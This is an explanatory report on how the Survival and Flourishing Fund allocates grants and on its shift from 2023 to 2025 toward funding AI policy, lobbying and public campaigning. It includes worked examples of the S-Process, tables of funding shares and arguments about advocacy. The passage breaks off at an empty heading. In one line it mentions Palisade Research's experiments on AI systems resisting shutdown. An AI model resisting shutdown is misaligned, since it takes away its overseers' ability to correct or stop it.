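# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's turn to AI policy and advocacy, 2023 to 2025

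## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides who gets money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) helps a few wealthy donors decide which charities and companies to support. It says it is concerned with the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, and most of its grants go to work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, recruits people to evaluate them and publishes the resulting recommendations. The donors then fund the grants. Most of the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, more of that money went to groups that work on AI policy, lobby for AI laws or warn the public.

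SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Tallinn had funded. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and co-developed its method for choosing grants. The first round distributed $2.01 million, according to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and the 2025 round came to almost $35 million.

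Other donors have sometimes used the same process. A forum notice, *the survival and flourishing fund grant applications open* (2021), lists the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb as a donor alongside Tallinn. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and other catastrophic risks, joined for a round in 2023. Tallinn was the only donor in the main rounds of 2024 and 2025.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder of AI safety work in these years. It advises donors on which grants to make, and its largest source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also a donor in SFF's 2026 round, alongside Tallinn.

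### The S-Process

SFF's main method is the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", which it described when announcing the results of a 2023 round (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). SFF and the donors first invite a panel of Recommenders to evaluate applications. Six served in that round and twelve in 2025. For each application they assess, Recommenders enter a marginal value function, a curve that shows how valuable one more dollar would be to the applicant at each level of funding. The curve normally slopes down, since a group's first $100,000 may pay for its director and its tenth $100,000 for something it could do without. In 2021, a Recommender drew the curve by setting three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between.

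The Recommenders then meet. They choose what to discuss by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like, and they revise their curves as they argue. The inputs become final at the end of the last meeting.

The donor also draws curves, which show how much the donor values each additional dollar a given Recommender directs. An algorithm then has the Recommenders take turns. On each turn, it assigns a small sum to the applicant that currently ranks highest on that Recommender's curves, and it continues until the money runs out. During the round, the panel and the donor can rerun the calculation with different inputs to see what many different delegations would produce. At the end, the donor may adjust the amounts and fund things not recommended through the process. In 2023, Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at MIT before the round had finished;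 the amount recommended in the round was $223,000.

In a hypothetical case, a donor has $600,000 and lets two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, direct $300,000 each. Ana thinks new AI laws are urgent, and Ben thinks lobbying is a waste of money. Three groups have applied, and each can use at most $300,000. The table shows how much each Recommender values a group's first, second and third $100,000, in arbitrary units.

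| Applicant | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Research institute | 6, 4, 2 | 7, 5, 4 |
| Lobby group | 10, 8, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Forecasting project | 3, 1, 0 | 6, 3, 1 |

In this example, each turn allocates $100,000 (the 2021 software moved $1,000), and a grant from either Recommender moves the group down both Recommenders' curves. Ana goes first and funds the lobby group, whose first $100,000 she values at 10. Ben funds the institute, whose first $100,000 he values at 7. Ana values the lobby group's next $100,000 at 8, still more than anything else, so she funds it again. Ben now values the institute's second $100,000 at 5 and the forecasters' first at 6, so he funds the forecasters. On their last turns, Ana funds the lobby group again (5, against 4 for the institute) and Ben funds the institute again (5, against 3 for the forecasters).

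The lobby group gets $300,000, the institute $200,000 and the forecasters $100,000. So the biggest grant goes to a group that half the panel considers worthless. Ben can't veto the grant, because his zero only withholds his own share of the money. If both had to agree, the lobby group would get nothing. If the donor averaged the two columns and funded the highest averages, the institute would come first with $300,000 and the lobby group would get $200,000. The result also depends on how much the donor trusts each of them. If Ana had $100,000 to direct and Ben had $500,000, the lobby group would still get $100,000.

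SFF's process favours grants that at least one Recommender is excited to fund, so SFF warns that its recommendations "do not especially represent the 'average' opinion of the group". Recommenders who object to a grant can publicly disown it. SFF then marks the grant with an asterisk, but it can still go ahead.

It is hard to tell from the grant lists whether people changed their minds. A large grant to a lobby group could come from one new Recommender with strong views, or from a donor who chose to defer to that person, even if nobody else on the panel changed their mind.

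### The other channels

A full round takes six to eight months, which is too slow for some applicants, so in 2022 SFF began to make Speculation Grants, which a single approver (a "Speculator") can make before a round ends. According to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, the program started with about 20 Speculators and about $4 million between them. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) described being offered $200,000 to distribute to charities "in any way I see fit". By February 2025 there were about 40 Speculators with a combined budget of about $20 million.

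According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) subtracts any Speculation Grant a group has already received from the amount the next round recommends, and recommends only the remainder, if any. The group therefore ends up with the larger of the two amounts. A group with a $50,000 Speculation Grant and a later recommendation of $200,000 gets $150,000 more. If the round recommends only $30,000, the group keeps its $50,000. SFF's lists show both figures, so adding them together counts the same money twice.

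Speculators also have a stake in choosing well, but only through the size of their budgets, which depends on how well they guess what the Recommenders will like. In SFF's example, a Speculator with $200,000 directs $50,000 to an institute, and the next round's Recommenders judge that money to be worth 33,000 times as much as the round's best dollar. Tallinn has set the pool for refilling budgets at three times the total value measured this way, so the Speculator gets back $99,000 and now has $249,000 to direct.

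Speculators also help decide which applications enter a round. Since 2024, applicants have had to request a Speculation Grant to enter, and only those who receive one are guaranteed a place. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) reported that over 95% of evaluated applications had received one. This probably explains why so many groups on the 2024 list have a Speculation Grant of just $10,000 or $20,000.

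Lightspeed Grants, a separate 2023 round that Tallinn mainly funded, had its own Recommenders. SFF published Lightspeed's results in the same table as those of its own second round that year. Lightspeed decided its grant amounts first, and SFF's panel took them into account to avoid funding the same need twice.

In 2024 SFF split the S-Process into three tracks. The Main Track kept six Recommenders, and the new Fairness and Freedom tracks got three each. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) invited work against monopoly and exclusion for the Fairness Track, and work against censorship and concentrated authority for the Freedom Track. SFF created the separate tracks because, according to both the announcement and its *S-Process Tracks*, the left tends to champion one of these values and the right the other, so a panel that seeks consensus will underrate both.

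A track's label is a weak guide to what its money funded, because every track can fund any eligible application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) attributes $13.99 million to the Freedom Track's Recommenders, more than three times the upper end of the advance estimate. Applications aimed at freedom alone received $1.11 million.

SFF also introduced a Synthetic Mean Recommender in 2024, a simulated panellist whose curves are the average of everyone else's. It directed about 9% of the recommended money that year and 10% in 2025, so the panel's average opinion now has some influence. But a group can get a recommendation with little or no help from it. In 2024 the entire recommendation for the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and presses for regulation, came from the Freedom Track, according to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process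 Recommendations Announcement* (2024). In 2025 the same track supplied 97% of the recommendation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The synthetic panellist allocated nothing to either group, though its budget was so small that it could fund only its top choices.

The Initiative Committee, also new in 2024, does not take applications. Tallinn discusses ideas with Critch and a second adviser, Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters approve or reject each grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says the committee approaches groups itself and will not normally answer proposals. Outsiders can see what the committee funded, but they have no list of rejected applicants to compare it with.

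Matching Pledges followed in 2025. The donor promises to pay only to match what other people give, at a rate the applicant picks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of an institute that asks for $35,000 outright and offers to raise $50,000, with the donor giving two dollars for each dollar raised. If the round recommends $100,000, the institute gets $35,000 as an ordinary grant and can claim the other $65,000 by raising $32,500.

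The algorithm favors applicants who accept such terms. It estimates how much the outside money would add to the grant's value and raises the Recommenders' curves in proportion. If the outside money would add 50%, a value of 6 on a curve becomes 9. Pledges made up about 28% of the money SFF recommended in 2025, and that money depends on other donors contributing.

Some money goes to organizations that are not charities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) opened the S-Process to for-profit companies for the first time. Tallinn pays most or all such grants through Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), a company that also builds SFF's software, and this route also matters for lobbying.

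### Four kinds of work, and what US tax law allows

Grants for "AI policy" can fund very different work, because people often use the term for everything that is not technical research. Governance research means studying how AI could or should be governed, without campaigning for a particular measure; the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain is an example. Policy advocacy means trying to persuade officials or legislators to adopt particular measures. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund did this when it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

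Public campaigning aims to move public opinion or mobilise citizens, as PauseAI does with its protests for a halt to the training of more powerful AI systems. Communications covers journalism, scenarios, polls, demonstrations and media work that inform people about AI risk, and includes the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains and supports reporters. Many groups do more than one kind of work. For example, the AI Policy Institute's polls count as communications, but presenting them to legislators does not.

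US tax law draws a narrower distinction, based on whether a group lobbies. Most American charities are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code. Donors can deduct gifts to them, and in exchange lobbying may not be a substantial part of their activities. A charity that wants a clearer limit can opt for a spending test. Its lobbying spending is then capped at 20% of its first $500,000 of annual spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year can therefore spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying. No more than a quarter of the allowance can go to "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators about a bill. Charities may not support or oppose candidates for office.

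Lobbying here means trying to influence specific legislation, such as by campaigning for a bill. It does not include a balanced study of a bill, advice to an agency about a regulation, or a documentary about AI risk that doesn't ask anyone to contact a legislator. Most governance research and communications therefore don't count toward the limit, and a charity can do a fair amount of policy advocacy as well.

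Social welfare organisations (section 501(c)(4)) can lobby without limit to further their purpose and can do some election work. Donors cannot deduct gifts to them as charitable contributions. Some groups run both a charity and a social welfare organisation. For example, the Center for AI Safety is a charity, and its Action Fund is a 501(c)(4).

The rules also restrict funders. A private foundation such as Good Ventures owes a tax on money it earmarks for lobbying, although it may give general support to a public charity that does some. Donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor suggests gifts, mostly pay other charities. SFF has one at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The charity running the account can pay a 501(c)(4) only for charitable purposes and must closely oversee the spending, so these funds are poorly suited to paying for lobbying. Individuals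 who give their own money directly, without taking the tax deduction, have far more freedom to fund it.

SFF's table for late 2023 lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's money under Tallinn's payments through SFC, with no receiving charity. SFC's template letter, *Grant Funding Award*, identifies Tallinn as the source of the money and restricts it to the stated purpose, but has no clause about lobbying.

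SFF labels nearly all its grants "general support", so the charities on its lists can also decide how much of their legal lobbying allowance to use. A group's legal form is therefore an unreliable sign of what it does. For example, the AI Policy Institute receives its SFF money through The Hack Foundation, a charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor. The foundation accepts gifts on the institute's behalf and takes legal responsibility for them, and any lobbying the institute does with that money counts against the foundation's limit.

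## What the grant lists show from 2022 to 2025

SFF's grants rarely have a stated purpose beyond general support, so the best available way to measure a turn to advocacy is to sort the grantees by their main work. A narrow count includes groups that mainly do policy advocacy or public campaigning on AI, and a wide count adds groups that mainly do communications work. Amounts are those recommended in each round, including any part already paid as a Speculation Grant.

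### The 2022 baseline and the first year after ChatGPT

SFF's two rounds in 2022 came to about $18.1 million, and none of it went to a group that mainly lobbied or campaigned on AI. The largest grants paid for technical research. *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022) lists a $2,179,000 grant to the Alignment Research Center, and Redwood Research received $1,274,000 in the earlier round. The grant closest to AI communications that year was $44,000 to the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022).

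The Recommenders did fund advocacy on other subjects. 1Day Sooner, which speaks for volunteers in medical trials that deliberately infect people, received $500,000, and the Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting, received $437,000. Five AI policy groups (the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Simon Institute, The Future Society, SaferAI and the Oxford China Policy Lab) received about $1.6 million, or 9% of the year's total. Some of these groups advise governments directly, so the figure of zero for AI advocacy depends on what counts as advocacy. Including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that received $908,000, would raise it to 5%.

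ChatGPT's release didn't immediately change SFF's priorities. In the first half of 2023 SFF distributed $21 million, about twice as much as in the previous round, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The biggest sums again went to technical work, with $3.2 million for the Alignment Research Center's team for testing dangerous capabilities and $3.1 million for the research nonprofit FAR AI. The *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) includes governance research, such as a project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, but no AI advocacy groups.

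Advocacy groups first appear in the second half of 2023, on the joint list with Lightspeed Grants. The table covers eight groups that come up in discussions of AI advocacy, including some with large research programs. A dash means the group is not on the list.

| Group | Late 2023, with Lightspeed | 2024 round | 2024 Initiative Committee | 2025 round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $420,000 | $1,621,000 | $1,000,000 | $772,000 | $3,813,000 |
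| Palisade Research | $566,000 | $586,000 | – | $1,133,000 | $2,285,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | – | $142,000 | $300,000 | $1,635,000 | $2,077,000 |
| MIRI | – | $54,000 | – | $1,607,000 | $1,661,000 |
| Encode | – | $50,000 | – | $516,000 | $566,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | – | $288,000 | – | – | $288,000 |
| PauseAI | $20,000 | – | – | – | $20,000 |
| ControlAI | – | – | – | – | $0 |

The Action Fund received more than the recommended $420,000 in 2023 because it already had a $600,000 Speculation Grant, which replaced the smaller recommendation. Its 2024 figure of $1,621,000 includes $1,120,000 advanced as a Speculation Grant.

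### PauseAI and ControlAI

PauseAI's only entry on the lists is the $20,000 from 2023, although Tallinn signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists two similar grants beside it, $88,900 for Holly Elmore's "AI Moratorium Movement" and $30,000 for Greg Colbourn's "AGI Moratorium". All three came through Lightspeed and together made up less than 1% of the money recommended that half-year.

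Elmore later founded PauseAI US, a separate organisation that holds protests and lobbies Congress for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development. PauseAI US (2024) reported in a fundraising appeal that it had received several Speculation Grants and then nothing from SFF's main round, which Elmore wrote was a surprise. The group had enough money to last until the end of the year and wanted $150,000 for the following six months. One respondent gave $90,000, more than any of the moratorium grants on SFF's lists.

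PauseAI US isn't on the 2024 list, even though SFF's Speculators had funded it. The list includes Speculation Grants only for groups that also received a recommendation, so SFF's total for pause campaigning is higher than the published figures. The difference is unknown but probably small, since the group's planned budget was only about $300,000 a year.

There is little evidence of why the round gave it nothing, because SFF publishes neither the Recommenders' reasons nor the names of rejected applicants. Some commenters on the appeal pointed to Tallinn's investments in AI companies, including Anthropic, but others replied that Tallinn generally doesn't vote on SFF grants. That year's panel put more than half of its advocacy money into the Action Fund, which was working on specific legislation, so it may have preferred that approach. Any reluctance to fund campaigns for a halt had faded by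 2025, when MIRI received $1.6 million.

ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on developing superintelligence, is missing from every round list from 2022 to 2025 and from the Initiative Committee's list. It may never have applied to SFF. Its own disclosures don't give enough detail to rule out money from Tallinn by another route. In the German parliament's lobbying register (Bundestag, 2026), ControlAI reports donations of between €110,001 and €120,000 for February to December 2025, and the only donor it names is an organisation called Secure Future Research. The entry gives a Washington address and may cover only ControlAI's American arm. The reported sum is far below the roughly $50 million a year that *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, estimates ControlAI would need for a real chance of achieving a ban.

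### Advocacy's share of each round

| Round | Total | Share to AI groups (rough) | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, both rounds | $18.1M | 40–60% | $0 | $0.04M (0.2%) |
| 2023, first half | $21M | 65–75% | $0 | $0 |
| 2023, second half, with Lightspeed | $18.8M | 65–85% | $1.4M (7%) | $1.6M (9%) |
| 2024 | $19.0M | 60–85% | $2.9M (15%) | $4.0M (21%) |
| 2025 | $34.3M | 80–90% | $6.0M (18%) | $10.1M (29%) |

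The AI shares are ranges because many grantees work on several things. The lower figure counts groups that work mainly on AI, and the higher one adds mixed groups such as Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. The 2025 range comes from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a forum post that classified 89 grantees based on their websites. Its best estimate was $29.4 million for AI, or 86%, followed by $2.6 million for biosecurity.

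The narrow count for late 2023 consists of the Action Fund, Palisade, the three moratorium grants and $250,000 for the Campaign for Responsible AI. The 2024 count consists of the six groups in the first table that received money in that round, plus the Midas Project ($31,000), which campaigns to hold AI companies to their promises, and Good Ancestors Policy ($171,000), which presses for AI safety measures in Australia. The 2025 count consists of the Action Fund, the AI Policy Institute, Palisade, MIRI, Encode and the Secure AI Project ($383,000), which promotes state AI safety bills. The Center for AI Policy had closed by then.

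The wide count adds about $225,000 in late 2023, mostly for AI Safety Info, a website that answers questions about AI risk. In 2024 it adds the Tarbell journalism program ($520,000), the AI Futures Project ($505,000) and a further $47,000 for AI Safety Info. In 2025 it adds:

- the AI Futures Project ($2,035,000), which published the *AI 2027* scenario;
- Tarbell ($783,000);
- CivAI ($600,000), which builds demonstrations of what AI can do;
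- the Center for Humane Technology ($468,000);
- Sage Future ($170,000), which makes interactive explainers about AI.

Most of the turn to advocacy had happened by 2024. From 2024 to 2025, advocacy funding in the narrow count doubled, but the whole round grew by 81%, so advocacy's share rose only from 15% to 18%. Funding for communications grew much faster, from $1.1 million to $4.1 million, and grants to the AI Futures Project made up half of that increase.

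The older policy groups also received more money as the fund turned to advocacy. The five that received a combined $1.6 million in 2022 received $1.9 million in 2024 and $2.3 million in 2025, though their share fell to 7% of the 2025 round.

The narrow group's share of funding was fairly steady over the last two rounds, but the Freedom Track directed much more of that money in the second. From 2024 to 2025, the group's share of Main Track funding fell from 21% to 13%, while its share of Freedom Track funding rose from 10% to 26%. In dollars, the Main Track's support for advocacy fell from $2.5 million to $2.0 million, while the Freedom Track's rose from $0.3 million to $3.6 million. All of the growth in advocacy money therefore came from the Freedom Track's three-person panel. Two of its members, Nell Watson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, served in both years.

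The 2025 figures may not reflect a broad change of opinion among Recommenders. The Freedom Track's total rose from $3.3 million to $14.0 million, which partly reflects how far Tallinn chose to defer to its members. With a smaller budget, the same members with the same views would have directed less money to advocacy.

In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), SFF also calculated how the 2025 panel would have distributed more money. The narrow group would have received about $320,000 (6%) of an extra $5 million, or $1.85 million (12%) of an extra $15 million, including $840,000 for the Action Fund and $460,000 for Palisade. Both shares are below the group's 18% in the actual round, so the panel seems to have already funded much of what it saw as the most valuable advocacy work. The largest single sum from the extra $15 million, $1.21 million, would have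 gone to METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models.

### MIRI's jump

MIRI's recommendation rose from $54,000 to $1,607,000 in a year. Of the new figure, $1,392,000 was a Matching Pledge, which required MIRI to raise a dollar from other donors by the end of 2025 for every dollar it claimed. The remaining $215,000 was the Speculation Grant that MIRI had already been awarded, so the round itself added only money that MIRI had to match. The same was true of Palisade, whose $1,133,000 consisted of a $205,000 Speculation Grant and a $928,000 pledge that it had to match by March 2026.

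Choosing a pledge probably helped both groups get larger recommendations, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives more weight to applications that choose one. Without pledges, the 2025 round totals $24.6 million, and the narrow group's share is 15%, the same as in 2024.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and Nate Soares, its president, were two of the six Main Track Recommenders in 2025. This looks like a conflict of interest, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement of the results gives no rule on such conflicts. But the Main Track supplied only $46,000 of MIRI's grant money that year, while the Freedom Track supplied $1,561,000. The Freedom Track had also supplied all of MIRI's $54,000 in 2024, when neither man was among the named Recommenders. Any votes they cast for their own employer therefore made little direct difference. They could still have influenced colleagues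 in discussion, but readers can't check this because SFF publishes totals for each track and not for each person.

In a smaller case from 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $33,000 for the Balsa Policy Institute, which Mowshowitz founded. All of it came from the Freedom Track, on which Mowshowitz sat, though one of the other two members may have directed it. Whatever SFF's private rules are, they evidently don't stop a track from funding an organisation run by one of its own members.

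### How much of this money paid for advocacy?

The largest uncertainty in the narrow count comes from MIRI and Palisade, which made up 45% of it in 2025. MIRI began as a research institute and still studies how governments could enforce limits on AI development, alongside its public campaign. Palisade runs experiments on dangerous AI behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, and presents the results to policymakers and the public. Both could spend SFF's money on any of this work. Open Philanthropy has also funded Palisade, which makes it even harder to tell which donor paid for what.

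If none of the money for these two groups counts as advocacy, the narrow share falls to 12% in 2024 and 10% in 2025. If half of it counts, the share is 14% in both years. If all of it counts, the shares are the 15% and 18% in the table. So it isn't clear that advocacy's share rose between the two rounds, though under all three assumptions it was far above 2022, when it was zero.

Both counts also exclude some grants that could arguably be included. They leave out the $1,146,000 that the charity side of the Center for AI Safety received in 2024, although some of its work is public communication. They also leave out the litigation group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which received $278,000 in 2024 and $150,000 in 2025.

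### Money outside the main rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $16.6 million in Initiative Committee grants for 2024, almost as much as in that year's S-Process round. The largest grant, $4 million, went to the Quebec AI institute Mila. The Action Fund and the AI Policy Institute together received $1.3 million, or 8% of the total. Another $1.2 million went to an AI safety project at HitRecord, the media company founded by the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, which brings the wide share to 15%.

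If these grants are added to the 2024 round, the narrow count for that year becomes $4.2 million out of $35.6 million, or 12%. This higher figure weakens the claim that advocacy money doubled in 2025. The committee's list has no grants from after 2024, and SFF warns that recent ones may be missing. If the committee gave nothing to advocacy in 2025, the total grew by about 40%. If it gave another $1.3 million, the total grew by nearly 70%. A separate 2024 round, described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), gave out $4.1 million, nearly all of it for chip technology to verify AI agreements, and funded no advocacy groups.

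Even the main lists contain only what SFF describes as "most" of its final recommendations, and some grants may fall through for practical reasons. Tallinn can also give money without involving SFF, so a group missing from the lists may still have his support.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in its 2026 round. It expected to announce the main results in September and the rest by the end of November, but no results appear to be public as of early December. Up to $12 million of this is for new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so AI's share of the total may well fall. The climate and animal welfare rounds invite policy advocacy.

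## The case for funding advocacy

People who want more money for AI advocacy usually worry that researchers may not learn how to make very powerful AI safe before companies build it. If so, they argue, governments have to slow the companies down, and somebody has to persuade governments to do it. They disagree about who should do the persuading and how much to ask for.

### Tallinn's priorities

Tallinn was interested in regulation well before ChatGPT. His interview with Palladium was titled *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’* (2019). But for years he also tried to influence AI companies, including DeepMind and Anthropic, by investing in them to "displace money that doesn't care". By April 2023, a month after the pause letter, he thought this had failed, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023).

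In a later podcast interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Tallinn called experiments at the frontier of AI "completely reckless" and gave a reason to doubt that safety research alone would help. Developers who understand a system better can also make it cheaper or more capable, so advances in safety quickly become advances in capability. Tallinn was therefore leaning towards built-in constraints, such as chips that shut down when they stop receiving signed authorisation codes. In a comment under *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn wrote that the top priority should be to "(quickly!) slow down the extinction race", to allow time for more deliberate measures.

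SFF passes these views on to applicants and evaluators as written priorities. Its *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) presented them as areas the fund's largest donor was "more interested in funding". The Future of Life Institute added its own statement in 2023, and SFF described Tallinn's 2024 and 2026 priorities as guidance. By about 2024, Tallinn's list included six ways to restrict AI: liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees, certification of data centres, speed limits and a global off-switch.

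Most of these would need a law or an agreement between governments, so a Recommender who shared Tallinn's priorities had a reason to fund lobbying. They also had a reason to fund governance research, since somebody has to work out how a global off-switch would operate. One critic on the forum LessWrong found the list too soft, arguing that AI companies could go along with complicated monitoring schemes and undermine them later. The critic suggested funding local campaigns against data centres instead. Tallinn replied that the list was more than a year old and "in bad need of an update".

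It is hard to say how much the priorities affected the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says its evaluators are free to support work outside the priorities and sometimes do. Tallinn may have more influence through the choice of evaluators, because SFF draws up the list of candidates with the donors.

### Green-Lowe's argument

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. In his seven-post series *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), he argues that donors fund more research than advocacy and should do the reverse.

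The argument begins with the claim that even a good policy idea has almost no chance of being enacted if nobody works for it, because politics is noisy and every serious proposal has opponents. This seems right, and a donor who prefers to fund research could accept it.

Green-Lowe then estimates that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. This ratio alone is weak evidence about where the next dollar should go, since a field might need three researchers per advocate, or ten. A donor needs to know how much one more of each would achieve. Green-Lowe argues that research has almost no political power of its own. A few researchers can make many advocates more effective, but no discovery could replace the advocates.

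The next premise is that the basic research is finished. As evidence, Green-Lowe lists eleven "orphaned" policies that academics proposed, often years ago, but that nobody has drafted in detail or taken to legislators. I expect most readers will find the list persuasive evidence of neglect, but it supports two different remedies.

Some of the missing work is drafting. A think tank could turn an academic paper into the text of a bill without lobbying anyone.

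Green-Lowe argues that donors fund so much research, rather than advocacy, because most of their staff come from research and may find research proposals easier to appreciate. To support this, Green-Lowe used LinkedIn profiles and official biographies to classify the backgrounds of people working on AI safety grants at five funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. Green-Lowe counted people with mixed backgrounds as fractions.

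| Background | People or posts | Counted as advocacy experts | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite advocacy expertise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close calls | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minor political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

That makes 3.8 researchers for every advocacy expert, but the figure depends heavily on the close calls, which include jobs that Longview had advertised but not yet filled. The ratio would be 2.2 if all five close calls counted as advocacy experts and 8.6 if they all counted as researchers. Green-Lowe also counted some recent graduates as researchers and left out SFF's anonymous Recommenders, who made up a quarter of the 2025 panel. Still, researchers outnumber advocacy experts on any reasonable count.

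It is harder to show that this staffing causes the funding pattern. Green-Lowe reaches that conclusion partly by elimination, having rejected the objective reasons for preferring research. But funders could have reasons they don't publish, such as a fear that lobbying will backfire, and people with political experience might share them. SFF fits the theory fairly well, since Green-Lowe rates its political expertise as above average and it also funds a good deal of advocacy. However, SFF also differs from the other funders in its main donor, who wants to slow AI down and can pay for lobbying without going through a charity.

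Green-Lowe's other complaint is that AI safety funders judge applications too informally. Green-Lowe spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services. In those competitions, independent judges scored applications using a written rubric that gave a set number of points for each result, and the organisers averaged the scores. With a rubric like this, applicants would at least know what a funder wants. But averaging could easily reduce funding for advocacy because, unlike the S-Process, it would give sceptics a say in every grant.

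### The Center for AI Policy as a test case

CAIP hired government relations and media specialists, each with at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill. They met with congressional staff, tried to shape bills and sought press coverage. SFF gave the group $288,000 in 2024, but Open Philanthropy decided not to fund it. Shortly afterward, in April 2025, Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert of its own. Green-Lowe appealed to the public for donations that spring, in the first post of the series. CAIP closed the same year for lack of money.

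Green-Lowe says CAIP never learned what its funders expected for $2 million, such as how many bills it should have edited or how many meetings it should have held. If donors had set out their expectations in 2023, Green-Lowe writes, CAIP might have changed its work, or Green-Lowe might have turned the job down.

This complaint is fair, but it also exposes a weakness in the case for advocacy. Meetings and press mentions show that a lobby group is busy, not that it changed a law, and several groups may claim credit for the same amendment. Green-Lowe concedes that AI governance offers little feedback, because donors may not learn whether their grants prevented a catastrophe until it is too late to adjust. That problem applies to lobbying as much as to research.

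CAIP's record is therefore weak evidence for or against funding advocacy. Congress passed no comprehensive AI safety law while CAIP existed, but that was too much to expect of one small group in about two years. Its closure is consistent with Green-Lowe's view that funders undervalue advocacy, but it is equally consistent with funders liking advocacy in general and thinking CAIP was a poor use of their money.

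### A popular movement

Holly Elmore wants the public to apply pressure. Elmore's group, PauseAI US, campaigns for a pause treaty, but Elmore expects it to have most of its impact by making more moderate measures possible. Protests show that some people take the danger seriously enough to go into the streets. A bill requiring safety tests may also sound modest to a legislator who has heard a demand for a complete pause. Political scientists call this the radical flank effect.

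Elmore also thinks that a pause is easier to explain than technical safety work and can unite people with very different worries. Elmore says the group's supporters include artists afraid of losing their work, members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and climate activists, as well as people who fear extinction.

The group was doing little lobbying when it made this case in November 2024. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, had spoken to 16 congressional offices since August and planned to reach more than 50 others in the next six months. De Simone reported that many had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI, and that they were more receptive than one might expect. His account is encouraging, but it comes from a fundraising appeal, and it takes little effort for a congressional office to listen politely.

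A radical flank can also hurt the moderates. Legislators may associate every AI bill with people who want to stop the technology, and a party that takes a side early may find it hard to change its position. When a forum user raised the danger of polarisation, Elmore answered that PauseAI US was bipartisan. Elmore also responded to the concern that a second Trump administration would make lobbying for a pause harder, saying that this made it more important to stay.

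Blunt messages also risk misleading a group's own supporters. In early 2024 PauseAI US protested against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon". A critic objected that OpenAI was only helping a defence research agency with open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. The critic said some protesters felt misled when they found out. Both sides had an interest in the argument, since the critic was raising money for a different campaign group, the AI Safety and Governance Fund.

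SFF's evaluators were also divided about the critic's group. Its founder reported that two Recommenders in the 2024 round had assessed it positively and one negatively. The negative reviewer worried that the project could leave effective altruism, the movement behind much AI safety funding, "swamped by normies with high inferential distances", meaning ordinary people who would need a lot of background explained to them. The reviewer added that the project might deserve some support but other applicants had to come first. The group kept its Speculation Grant and got nothing more from the round.

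Tallinn has said that Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) panels often debate whether a grant might do more harm than good. The panels seem to have become more favourable to protest groups since then. SFF's final recommendations for the 2026 Main Round include $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz for PauseAI Global, which is separate from Elmore's organisation.

### ControlAI's price for a ban

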